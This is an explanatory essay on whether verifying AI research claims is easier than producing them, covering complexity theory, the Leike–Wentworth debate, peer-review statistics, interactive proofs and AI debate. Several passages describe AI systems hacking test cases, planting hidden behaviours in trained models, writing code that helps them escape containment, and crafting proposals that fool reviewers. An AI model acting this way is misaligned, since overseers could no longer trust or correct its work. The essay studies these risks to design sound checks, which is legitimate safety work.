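# Whether checking AI research claims is easier than producing them

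## What it means for checking to be easier than producing

AI researchers make very different kinds of claims about the systems they build, such as "this training change raises a test score" and "this model will not deceive its users". Someone who doubts the first claim can train the model with and without the change and compare the scores. It is much less obvious how to check the second, because someone could question the model for a week without catching a lie, and the model may still lie later to another user, on a subject the tester never raised.

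Each claim has a producer, the person or AI system that came up with the claim and its support, and a checker, the person, program or AI system that decides whether to accept it. Checking a crossword or sudoku solution is clearly easier than producing one. How far that holds for AI research is an open question, and the answer may differ between its two main branches. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply. Alignment research aims to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and to find out whether they do.

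The question has become pressing as AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development, according to the Reuters story in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Leading a task means completing most of it from high-level instructions while people only supervise, as the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 explained in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). People who only supervise contribute what they can check, so the value of the work depends on how much of it they, or AI systems they have reason to trust, can check. The 26% figure illustrates the problem, because nobody without Anthropic's internal records can repeat the measurement. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from those records, Claude studied how much of each task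 AI had done, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

### P, NP and one worked puzzle

Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require, gives the idea an exact form. Take eight numbers:

19, 34, 47, 58, 73, 86, 95, 112

Do some of them add up to exactly 249? This is an instance of the subset-sum problem. Each number is either in or out, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible selections, and a person with no better idea has to go through them. A person who receives the answer 34, 47, 73, 95 needs only three additions: 34 + 47 = 81, 81 + 73 = 154, 154 + 95 = 249. (No other selection works.)

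Trying every selection of eight numbers is easy. With 100 numbers there are 2¹⁰⁰ selections, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, while checking a proposed selection still takes at most 99 additions. One faster method splits the list into halves, writes out every sum that each half can make, and looks for one sum from each half that together hit the target. For the eight numbers above, this replaces one list of 256 sums with two lists of 16, and for n numbers the work grows roughly as 2 to the power n/2 instead of 2 to the power n. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of results that an OpenAI model produced, includes a method that reduces the exponent from n/2 to 0.49n. The growth is still exponential, and every 100 extra numbers multiply the work by about 2⁴⁹, or 560 trillion.

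P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, such as the list 34, 47, 73, 95, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Everything in P is also in NP, because an algorithm that solves a problem in polynomial time can confirm a "yes" without a certificate. Nobody has settled whether NP contains anything outside P. Subset sum is one of the hardest problems in NP, in the sense that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other problem in NP.

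Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, as Basu and Sabin noted in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous to publish* (2026), but no one has proved it. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson put his confidence in it at 96% in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), which he posted in November, just after AI systems at Anthropic and OpenAI had proved an algebraic analogue.

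The conjecture also concerns only worst cases. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance of subset sum, but the instances that people care about might still be easy. Lance Fortnow, another complexity theorist, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that P ≠ NP could be true while existing solvers work well on the problems that matter to us. He also wrote that P = NP could be true because of an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

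The definition of NP guarantees short certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers, and this further limit matters more for research claims. If the target in the puzzle were 250 instead of 249, no selection would work. A sceptic could confirm this by the method of halves, taking each of the 16 sums that the first four numbers make and checking that the last four never supply the remainder. But no list of four numbers could serve as a certificate. Some "no" answers do have short proofs. If all eight numbers were even, for example, one sentence would prove that no selection adds up to 249. But no one has found a kind of short certificate that covers every "no".

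### What a check costs, and how often it errs

The cost of producing a claim is everything the producer spends to arrive at the claim and its support, in working time, computing and money, including the attempts that failed. The cost of checking is everything the checker spends before she accepts or rejects, including any tools she has to build first. The generation-verification gap is the difference between them, for a stated error rate ε:

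gap(ε) = cost of producing − cost of checking to error rate ε

Checking something isn't always easier than producing it. The AI researcher Jason Wei collected cases where it is and cases where it isn't in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every factual statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but a trial of whether it does people good would take years. Wei also observed that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key lets a marker grade a competition problem at a glance, and a good set of test cases makes code similarly quick to check. But someone has to prepare the answer key, which is worth the effort only if many answers to the same question need checking, and most research questions have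 no answer key yet. The alignment researchers Jan Leike and John Wentworth have used everyday cases like these to reach opposite conclusions about whether people could safely hand alignment research to AI systems.

The error rate belongs in the definition because the effort of checking is meaningless without it. If 80 of every 100 claims are true, a checker who accepts everything does no work and is right 80% of the time. A checker who rejects everything also does no work and never accepts a false claim. It takes effort to avoid both accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. Complexity theorists call a check complete if it accepts true claims, and sound if it rejects false ones whatever the producer does.

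Both properties come in degrees:

- A check has completeness error at most α if, for every true claim, there is some support that leads the checker to accept with probability at least 1 − α.
- A check has soundness error at most β if, for every false claim, no support that any producer could offer leads the checker to accept with probability above β.

When the claim is that some selection of the numbers adds up to a given target, checking a proposed selection by addition never accepts a false claim or rejects a correct selection. The right four numbers always pass for 249, and no selection passes for 250 because none adds up to it.

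Soundness is a much stronger property than a good track record because it must hold whatever the producer does. Suppose a reviewer misses one in four of the errors that honest colleagues make. If three such reviewers err independently, only one error in 64 gets past all of them, for three times the reviewing work. But if a producer learns which kind of error these reviewers overlook and makes only that kind, every error gets past all three. The one-in-four rate was accurate for colleagues' errors, but it doesn't limit the share of this producer's errors that get through. The producer need not be malicious or even human, because training that rewards an AI system for passing a check will favour whatever passes, including errors. Complexity theorists use interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger producer, to get guarantees that hold even against such a producer.

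### Confirming, repeating and judging

People use the word "checking" for at least three activities, with very different costs.

Checking a proof or calculation means seeing whether each step follows from the ones before. Everything needed is on the page, and a computer can often do the checking. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, is designed for this.

A checker who repeats an experiment to see whether the same result appears does not have to pay for the producer's failed attempts. She may still have to pay in full for the successful one, which is expensive for a large training run. She also needs the model, data and code, which companies often do not release.

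Judging what a result implies means deciding whether it supports the conclusion someone has drawn from it. Rerunning an experiment can confirm that a model's test score went up, but that alone doesn't show that the model has become more capable. The score is only a proxy, a measurable substitute for capability.

Confirming that a result is correct is very different from judging what it means in practice, as a recent case in mathematics shows. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard problem in NP takes exponential time to solve. Computer scientists had based many other results on it. OpenAI reported a version of the proof verified in Lean. Stefan Szeider then calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the new algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2 to the power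 131,071 variables and clauses. On any input that fits in the memory of any computer, the algorithm is therefore an exhaustive search. The theorem stands, but solving such problems in practice takes as long as it did before.

Even when a machine confirms a proof, someone still has to judge whether it proves the intended theorem. Gasarch warned in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that a person or model can translate a theorem into Lean wrongly, so that Lean confirms a proof of something nobody meant to prove. Szeider also checked for this and found that the Lean statement correctly expressed the intended result, though for a somewhat weaker bound.

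In AI research, claims that are hard to repeat are often also hard to judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had access to internal evidence at Anthropic on how much AI speeds up the company's research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot redo the analysis. Access alone would not have settled the matter for them, because METR's staff had seen the redacted material and reported that much of it allowed several plausible readings.

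### Four forms of claim

The work of checking a claim depends at least as much on its logical form as on its subject. A single example is enough to establish an existence claim, such as "some selection makes 249" in the puzzle above. An absence claim, such as "no selection makes 250", is a claim that something never or almost never happens. One counterexample can refute it, but no single example can establish it. A distributional claim is about behaviour over a whole range of inputs, weighted by how often they occur. An optimality claim is a claim that nothing else would do better. All four forms appear in both branches of research.

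| Form | Capabilities example | Alignment example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | This model can solve this task. | This model has deceived a user at least once. |
| Absence | This model cannot break into this server, however anyone prompts it. | This model never deceives its users. |
| Distributional | This model correctly answers nine in ten of the questions its customers send. | This model deceives in fewer than one conversation in a million. |
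| Optimality | No prompt gets more out of this model. | No attacker could draw worse behaviour from this model than its testers did. |

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in neural networks, is a recent example of the difference between proving that a method exists and proving that it is the best one. In early October 2026 OpenAI released a proof that some method multiplies two n-by-n tables of numbers in roughly n to the power 9/4 steps. The proof only had to present one method and count its steps. Whether a faster method existed remained open until 24 November, when OpenAI proved that none does. That argument had to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), called this second result the bigger shock, because he had never expected such a result to be much easier than proving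 P ≠ NP. Mathematicians can at least hope for a proof of this kind, but a researcher who claims that no prompt gets more out of a model usually has only a list of the prompts she tried.

The form of a claim can be unclear from its wording. "This training change raises a test score" may mean that the score rose in one pair of runs, which a single comparison can settle. It may also mean that the change raises the score on average across the random starting points from which training can begin. That is a distributional claim, and the checker needs many runs to test it. "This model will not deceive its users" is worded as an absence claim, but few researchers would defend it in that form. A checker will usually ask for a rate of deception instead, and the rate she asks for largely determines how much testing she needs. A behaviour that occurs once in a million conversations has only about a 1%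 chance of appearing in a test of ten thousand.

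## The argument from analogy, and the counterexamples

In December 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that AI systems could do most alignment research while people focused on evaluating it. The plan saves effort only if evaluating the research takes much less effort than doing it. Leike called "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle and gave examples from five areas. He added that the examples do not imply that the principle holds for alignment research, though he thought they were strong evidence that it does.

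His formal example was the belief that P ≠ NP. He also pointed to sports and games, where spectators can see who is winning although few of them could play at that level, and to consumer products, since buyers can compare two smartphones without being able to build either. For jobs, he argued that it would be too expensive for a company to spend as long assessing an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If quick assessments were worthless, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random, and companies that skipped assessment would outcompete the rest.

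Most of these examples are weak evidence because people chose or designed them to be easy to judge. Football has a scoreboard, and Leike himself observed that a contest nobody could judge would not be worth watching. John Wentworth, who rejects the principle, argued more generally that people come across a lot of easily checked work because it is the easiest to delegate and sell. Leike gave nutritional supplements as an example of something harder to check. Buyers would need a laboratory to tell whether a product contains what its maker claims, and low-quality supplements flood the market. In a talk the following February, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), he added that he did not know whether anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good.

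Only some kinds of work are easy to judge, and we cannot tell from the analogy alone whether AI research is one of them. Leike's fifth example is about research itself and includes numbers.

### What the NeurIPS experiments measured

In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, sent a random tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike called this rate incredibly high, given that about a hundred times more effort went into writing the papers than into reviewing them. He estimated that a paper takes its authors more than 1,000 hours, and that it gets four reviews of three hours each.

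The hours are Leike's own rough figures. The 77% agreement matches the organisers' count. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) reported that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gave counts for the smaller 2014 experiment, in which the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

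But two committees that reject most papers will often agree even if neither reads a word. Suppose each accepts a quarter of the papers at random. Both accept 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of them and both reject 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25%, so they agree on 62.5%. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.77 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.39

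The committees in the 2021 experiment actually accepted 22.7% of the papers, which raises chance agreement to 64.9% and lowers kappa to about 0.35. Beygelzimer and colleagues reported the same result as a 35% improvement over random decisions, compared with 31% for 2014.

Leike also wrote that committees agreed 94% of the time on the papers they rated highly enough for a talk or a "spotlight". This figure is almost no evidence that the committees agreed on the best papers, because it mostly counts papers that neither committee picked. One committee picked 29 of the 882 papers and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. That amounts to agreement on about 94.6% of papers, and two committees choosing at random at the same rates would have agreed on 94.1%. Kappa for these choices is about 0.08, and the organisers put the improvement over chance at only 3%. Each committee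 rejected outright more than half of the papers that the other chose as spotlights.

Leike compared the committees favourably with the people OpenAI paid to label its models' answers, who agreed with one another 70–80% of the time. That figure also needs correcting for chance agreement. If the labellers were choosing between two equally likely options, they would agree half the time by chance, so 75% agreement would give a kappa of 0.5.

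The reviews still have some value. Leike asked whether reviewers agree more often than chance, and they clearly do, with about 1% of the effort of writing the papers. But a paper that one committee accepted had a 50.6% chance of rejection by the other. About half the list of accepted papers would change if the conference reran its reviews, in both 2014 and 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

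Some of the disagreement is harmless. When the organisers asked the senior academics who had overseen the disputed papers what had happened, they called the paper borderline in 48% of their answers. In other cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or close earlier work that the other had missed. Twice the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

Agreement between reviewers also doesn't show that they are correct. Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees would agree perfectly if both accepted papers according to the number of references. As an outside standard, they used the number of citations that papers from 2014 had received seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They concluded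 that the reviews had identified poor papers well but not good ones. Citations are a crude proxy, since a wrong paper can be influential, and accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to see. Even so, these results don't show that reviewers could tell a good paper from a very good one.

A reviewer's verdict also combines judgements about whether a paper's claims are true and whether they are interesting. In *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions*, NeurIPS organisers suggested that assessing a paper's quality may have "no objectively right answer". Three hours is too little time to repeat most experiments, so reviewers mostly judge the written account. Leike claimed only that checking is easier than producing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

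### The exceptions Leike granted

Leike listed cases in which his principle fails. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. It is very hard to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog, though encrypting such a picture is easy.

He thought that work made to deceive might be much harder to evaluate than honest work. Programs that play the board game Go better than any person still lose to simple tricks that someone has searched for. In alignment research, a malicious AI system could write training code that looks normal and plant a hidden behaviour in the trained model just by controlling the random numbers the code uses. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

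Code is even harder to check when running it might be unsafe. Programmers usually test code by running it, but if the code might help an AI system break out of its restricted environment, someone has to review it first. Leike thought it could then be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find a hidden flaw in it. He cited Rice's theorem, which rules out any general procedure for deciding from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property.

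These last two exceptions matter a lot for his plan, because the producer in it is an AI system that people do not yet have reason to trust. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike listed worrying signs in earlier models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, tended toward "hacking test cases", which means getting code past its tests without doing the job properly.

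### Programs that halt

Wentworth objected to the argument from P and NP. NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the claim that checking is easier than producing in NP covers only problems chosen for easy checking, which makes it much less impressive. He also offered a counterexample. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually finishes, is easier than deciding whether a given program halts.

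Writing a program can be easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose there were such a program, H. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code. If D loops forever when H outputs "halts" and stops when H outputs "never halts", H is wrong about D either way.

However, the example compares writing one program of the producer's choosing with checking every program that anyone could write. Checking the one-word program is as trivial as writing it, because the program contains no loops.

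More importantly, a producer who knows why her program halts can tell the checker. For example, a loop might start a counter at 1,000, subtract one on each pass and stop at zero. Those facts prove that it halts, and a checker can confirm them by reading the code. If a producer instead submits a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one, the checker doesn't know whether it will halt, but she can reject it and ask for another. One of Wentworth's critics compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile.

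A checker who insists on a reason to believe that a program halts keeps her check sound but makes it incomplete, because she will reject some programs that do halt. This tradeoff is good if any halting program will do, but worse if she needs a verdict on a particular object, such as an AI system that a company has already spent a fortune training. She can still ask for a replacement, but that requires another training run.

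The same answer applies to some of Leike's exceptions. Someone who claims that a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog can hand over the key. The product of two large primes is easy to make but hard to recognise until the producer reveals the primes. When Leike brought up signatures in his talk, a member of the audience pointed out that digital ones are hard to forge and easy for everyone to verify. Unlike handwriting, digital signatures were designed by cryptographers to have both properties.

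The counterexample supports a narrower claim than Wentworth's slogan, but that claim covers important cases in which a producer cannot give reasons for its answer. Leike discussed an AI system that reliably recognizes prime numbers but can give no evidence that they are prime. He proposed rejecting any code that relied on these judgments and accepting slower code instead. He also described a system that predicts how drugs act on the body but cannot explain its predictions. If it designed a drug, even people with AI assistance could not tell whether the drug was safe without a human trial, and the trial would miss harms that took many years to appear. Leike accepted that his method would not work well in that case.

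Other claims are hard to check because they cover every case. Wentworth told critics that the halting problem is hard because the checker has to be right about all inputs, especially when an opponent is looking for one that fools it. Software security is a practical example, since a defender has to search everywhere for a flaw that an attacker can hide in one place.

The critics replied that a defender can have help finding flaws. Once someone points out a flaw, confirming it is usually easy, even in entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers try to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. Wentworth answered that people would not notice flaws that nobody could make them understand, so their failure to find examples is weak evidence that none exist. That is true, but researchers can partly test whether such flaws exist by looking for ones that take ten or a hundred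 hours to confirm, in fields such as security where someone can settle an argument by carrying out the attack.

The two sides are largely talking about different kinds of claim: existence claims, such as "this code has a flaw," and absence claims, such as "this code has no flaws." An AI assistant that finds a flaw makes the existence claim easy to check. But a developer who fixes every flaw her assistant reports has confirmed only existence claims, and she still doesn't know whether the assistant missed a flaw or withheld one.

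### Who supplies the evidence, and who prepares the check

Jason Wei's example of a diet of bison and broccoli is easier to produce than to check only if the producer has to supply nothing more than the suggestion. If she must also supply a trial, her work takes years, while a reader who trusts the data can assess her report in an afternoon. As with halting programs, the difference in effort depends on what the checker can require from the producer.

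*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* quotes Brandolini's law, the adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. The adage describes what happens when checkers cannot require any support for a claim. It is not based on measurement, but it describes a real risk for anyone who receives research claims from a system that can write thousands of them a day. Ignoring unsupported claims removes much of that burden, though it does not help with claims whose support is plausible but faulty.

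Wei's easy-to-check examples also depend on the exact claim being checked. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years. Wei noted that any layperson can quickly see whether the site works, but that check does not show whether it leaks passwords.

Wei went on to propose a "verifier's law", that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He calls a task verifiable if everyone agrees what a good solution is, and if checks are quick, can be run in large numbers, track quality closely and can rank solutions by degree. His evidence is that AI systems have solved most of the popular benchmarks, nearly all of which have the first four of these features. That evidence isn't enough to show that the relationship is proportional. If the general idea is right, though, AI systems will improve fastest at research that is easy to check, and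 their success there will be a poor guide to how well they do other research. Conference reviewing falls short on at least two of the features, since reviewers don't all agree on what a good paper is and their verdicts don't track quality closely.

Preparation can make a task easier to check, as an answer key does for a competition problem, but it may take more work than everything that follows. In a discussion of another of Leike's essays, *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), one participant gave the example of AES, a widely used encryption standard. He guessed that designing AES took perhaps a tenth of the effort cryptographers had spent learning to recognise a good cipher, which included discovering the attacks a cipher has to withstand. Even now nobody can prove that AES is secure. The person he was debating still thought it obvious that recognising a good cipher is easier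 than inventing one. Both can be right, because only the first participant counted the preparation as part of checking.

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether alignment research has had this preparation. One side argued that evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields define precisely what they study, and that alignment researchers have no such definitions of what they care about. The other side replied that researchers also recognise a good definition more easily than they invent one. They placed alignment somewhere in the middle, with large differences between its branches. Joe Carlsmith likewise wrote in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) that human evaluation has a better record in empirical science than in philosophy.

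### Easier, and easier by enough

Aaron Scher, another critic of the principle, distinguished two claims that its supporters tend to conflate. He thought it very likely that checking automated alignment research would be somewhat easier than doing it, but saw little evidence that it would be so much easier that it would significantly change people's ability to automate the work.

He was responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written that a paper took him months or years to write and that he could tell in a couple of hours whether someone else's was any good. Scher answered that whole fields have spent years building on false results, as psychologists did before their replication crisis. In AI, he said, people outside the leading companies still did not know whether DPO, a method of training models on human preferences, was better than the older method, PPO, a year and dozens of papers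 after DPO was introduced. By his recollection, alignment researchers also took between four and eight months to decide that CCS, a technique for reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity, did not work well, although many had read the original paper. He acknowledged that this summary was contentious. In his 2022 essay, Leike mentions a recent paper on reading out a model's beliefs, probably the CCS paper, as a possible help "if this replicates".

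Scher suspected that people who feel confident about judging papers are remembering the bad ones they spotted. Spotting bad papers is not enough to find the few that one can build on. The NeurIPS citation data fit this suspicion. Cortes and Lawrence found some correlation between reviewers' scores and citations for rejected papers, but detected none for accepted ones.

If AI systems write alignment proposals and reviewers choose among them, success depends far more on how rarely the reviewers accept bad proposals than on how much time reviewing saves. Suppose that AI systems write 1,000 proposals, of which 50 would work, and that reviewers accept 80% of the proposals that would work and 10% of those that would not. They would accept 40 working proposals and 95 failures. About seven in ten accepted proposals would therefore fail, even if reviewing a proposal took a hundredth of the effort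 of writing it. If the reviewers accepted only one in a thousand of the bad proposals, they would have 40 successes and about one failure.

In the discussion of his *Minimal viable product* essay, Leike made a similar distinction. A strong version of his claim is that people without assistance would accept no bad proposals, which he thought unlikely. He cared less about good proposals that people wrongly reject, because more computing power can produce more proposals. His weaker version is that people with AI assistance at both tasks are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. He was fairly optimistic that this would be enough, but the weaker version is a prediction about tools, and analogies with football and smartphones give it little support.

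How many bad proposals a reviewer sees also depends on how the producer generates them. One participant imagined all possible proposals as strings of 10,000 bits and supposed that 2²⁰⁰ of them look promising to a reviewer but only 2¹⁰⁰ would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of working. But the same calculation would imply that almost none of human researchers' proposals work. Another participant objected that it ignores how capable the writer is, and producers do not pick at random. If training rewards a system for impressing reviewers, though, it may well favour proposals that fool them. A system that only imitates existing research would face less of this pressure.

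### Whether a human solution could convince anyone

Leike also made an argument that does not rely on analogy. Suppose alignment research is no easier to evaluate than to produce. Then a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, because others could not tell whether the solution was any good. Every company building advanced AI would have to find a solution for itself. So people who reject automated research on these grounds should be just as pessimistic about research by humans.

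One reply was that people are too easy to convince, not too hard. Informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws, as the history of philosophy and cryptography shows. Formal proofs help only in part, because someone still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match what people care about. Researchers who learned to distrust their first impressions would look for flaws, then for flaws in the objections, and it is unclear when they could safely stop and switch the system on. This reply accepts Leike's premise but implies that the situation is worse, because a field that readily adopts bad solutions is in more danger than one that adopts none.

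Another reply is that the human case differs from the automated one. Proposals by human researchers may contain honest mistakes, but few people deliberately write one that looks safe and is not, and readers rely on that good faith without noticing. A researcher can also examine how she reached her idea and show others enough of her thinking to make it hard to fake. An AI system may reach its answer in a very different way and then write a convincing human-style explanation. Checks that are not strictly sound can therefore be enough for science among humans, but not for a company that hands research to an AI system it does not yet trust.

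## Proof systems that let a weak checker test a strong producer

Interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a much stronger producer, are not limited to NP. By asking random questions, the checker can verify claims for which nobody knows a short written proof, including many claims that something does not exist.

A logical formula is unsatisfiable if no assignment of true or false to its variables makes the whole formula true. As in the subset-sum puzzle, one example proves a "yes", but no known kind of short certificate covers every "no". With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, and no disk could hold a list of where each one fails.

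### The sum-check protocol

A logical formula becomes a polynomial if we write 1 for true and 0 for false, and replace "not a" with 1 − a, "a and b" with ab, and "a or b" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The polynomial equals 1 for every assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for every other assignment. Its sum over all assignments is therefore the number that satisfy the formula, so "no assignment satisfies this formula" becomes "this sum is 0". The sum-check protocol lets a checker verify such a sum without adding up the terms.

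A tiny polynomial is enough to show how it works. Let g(x, y) = xy + x + 1, and do all arithmetic modulo 97, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 97. The producer claims that the values of g add up to 7 when x and y each run over 0 and 1. (This is true, since the four values are 1, 1, 2 and 3.)

1. The producer adds up g over y only, leaving x open, and sends the result, 3x + 2. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 2 + 5 = 7, as claimed.
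2. The checker picks a random number from 0 to 96, say x = 10. The line she received gives 32 there, so the producer must now defend the claim that g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 32.
3. The producer sends g(10, y), which is 10y + 11. The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1 and gets 11 + 21 = 32.
4. The checker picks y = 5. The second line gives 61. She computes g(10, 5) = 50 + 10 + 1 = 61 herself and accepts.

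Suppose the producer claims a sum of 8. The true line, 3x + 2, would fail the first test, so the producer has to send a different one, such as 4x + 2, which gives 2 + 6 = 8. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and these two meet at x = 0. Unless the checker picks 0, the producer must defend another false claim. At x = 10 the false line gives 42, but the true value is 32. The producer can send 20y + 11, which gives 11 + 31 = 42, but this line agrees with the true one only at y = 0. At y = 5 the false line gives 111, which is 14 modulo 97, but the checker computes the true value, 61, and rejects the claim.

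Any false line the producer sends agrees with the true one at no more than one of the 97 numbers the checker can pick, so over the two rounds a false sum passes with probability at most 2/97, or about 2%. The producer must send each line before learning the checker's next number. Otherwise it could choose a false line that agrees with the true one at that number.

If a polynomial has n variables and degree at most d in each, and arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, the checker accepts a false sum with probability at most nd/p. For example, take a formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions that must all hold, each mentioning a variable at most once. Its polynomial has degree at most 400 in each variable. If p is just above 2¹⁰⁰, so that the count of satisfying assignments cannot wrap around to 0, the checker accepts a false claim less than once in 10²⁵ attempts. It reads 100 short polynomials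 and evaluates the full polynomial at a single point.

### How strong the honest producer must be

The class IP consists of problems that a polynomial-time checker can verify by questioning a producer in this way, with a small chance of error. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponential time. Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE contains all of NP, the matching absence claims, and some optimality claims, such as the claim that no other opening move does better in a board game with a limited number of turns.

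The theorem allows the honest producer unlimited computing power, and the producer may need it. To send the first polynomial for the 100-variable formula, it has to add up values over all 2⁹⁹ assignments of the other variables, which no AI system could do by brute force.

In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum gave a protocol for producers with ordinary computing power. As *Delegating Computation* (Jin, 2024) explains, the protocol treats a computation as a circuit of S simple gates in d layers. Starting from the claimed output, the two sides use sum-check to turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below, until they reach the input, which the checker can inspect directly. The checker always accepts a correct output and accepts a wrong one with probability at most 1/100. The producer's time is polynomial in S. The checker's time depends on the input length and d, and on S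 only through its logarithm.

Complexity theorists call such proofs doubly efficient. They save the checker the most work when much of the computation runs in parallel. Training a neural network is a long chain of updates, each dependent on the one before, so d grows with the length of the training run. Cryptographers have also built very short proofs that are sound only against producers with limited computing power. These are already in wide use, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026).

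All these methods need a complete mathematical description of the computation. At the end of the example, the checker could evaluate g at (10, 5), a point that corresponds to no combination of true and false, because she had the formula. If part of a claim is a person's verdict on whether a paragraph is misleading, there is no formula for the verdict, and the person can't supply its value at a point like (10, 5).

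Complexity theorists model a human judge as a black box that answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE is false when the computation includes a black box. Chen and colleagues give an intuitive reason. If a conclusion depends on all of a million human verdicts, a single false verdict can change it, so the checker has to examine them all.

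### Two debaters and one disputed step

A second producer can find the false verdict for the checker. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning.

They illustrated the idea by counting primes. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She has to state how many lie in each half of the range, and her two numbers must add up to 169, so at least one of them is wrong. If she gives 95 for the lower half and 74 for the upper half, her opponent Bob points to the upper half, where the true count is 73. Alice then has to split that range in the same way. After about ten rounds, Alice and Bob disagree about whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to check about ten additions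 and test that number.

The debate is short because it follows a single path through a very large tree of possible arguments. It covers all of PSPACE, as questioning a single producer does, but it also works when the judge is a black box. The proof again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Bob in particular must always know which half contains the error. For human judges and real AI systems, Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show whether this is true in a given setting.

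In a 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reduced the demands on the debaters. In their protocol, Alice writes out every step of her computation, Bob points to a step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the computation has T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not depend on T.

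The steps can include matters of opinion. In one example, an AI system reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps college students learn has to exclude those with clear methodological flaws. For each study, Alice states how likely a human is to see such a flaw. If she says three in four and Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters. Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three quarters.

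This version requires that small changes in the individual judgements do not add up to a large change in the conclusion. The number of judgements it needs is constant but can be very large. Even if the conclusion is no more sensitive than the individual judgements, the constants in the published protocol imply millions of ratings for the disputed step.

A judge has much less to do when each step can be checked with perfect reliability. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge has to read. If one debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate in a circuit of a million gates, her opponent, Bob, needs about 20 bits to name the gate he disputes. The judge reads those 20 bits plus the values of that gate and its two inputs, about 23 bits in total. The paper proves that the number of bits grows only logarithmically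 for every problem that debate can decide efficiently, though it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The number of bits is also a poor measure of a human judge's effort, since she may have to read a lot of background before she can judge one line of an argument.

### When nobody can find the flaw
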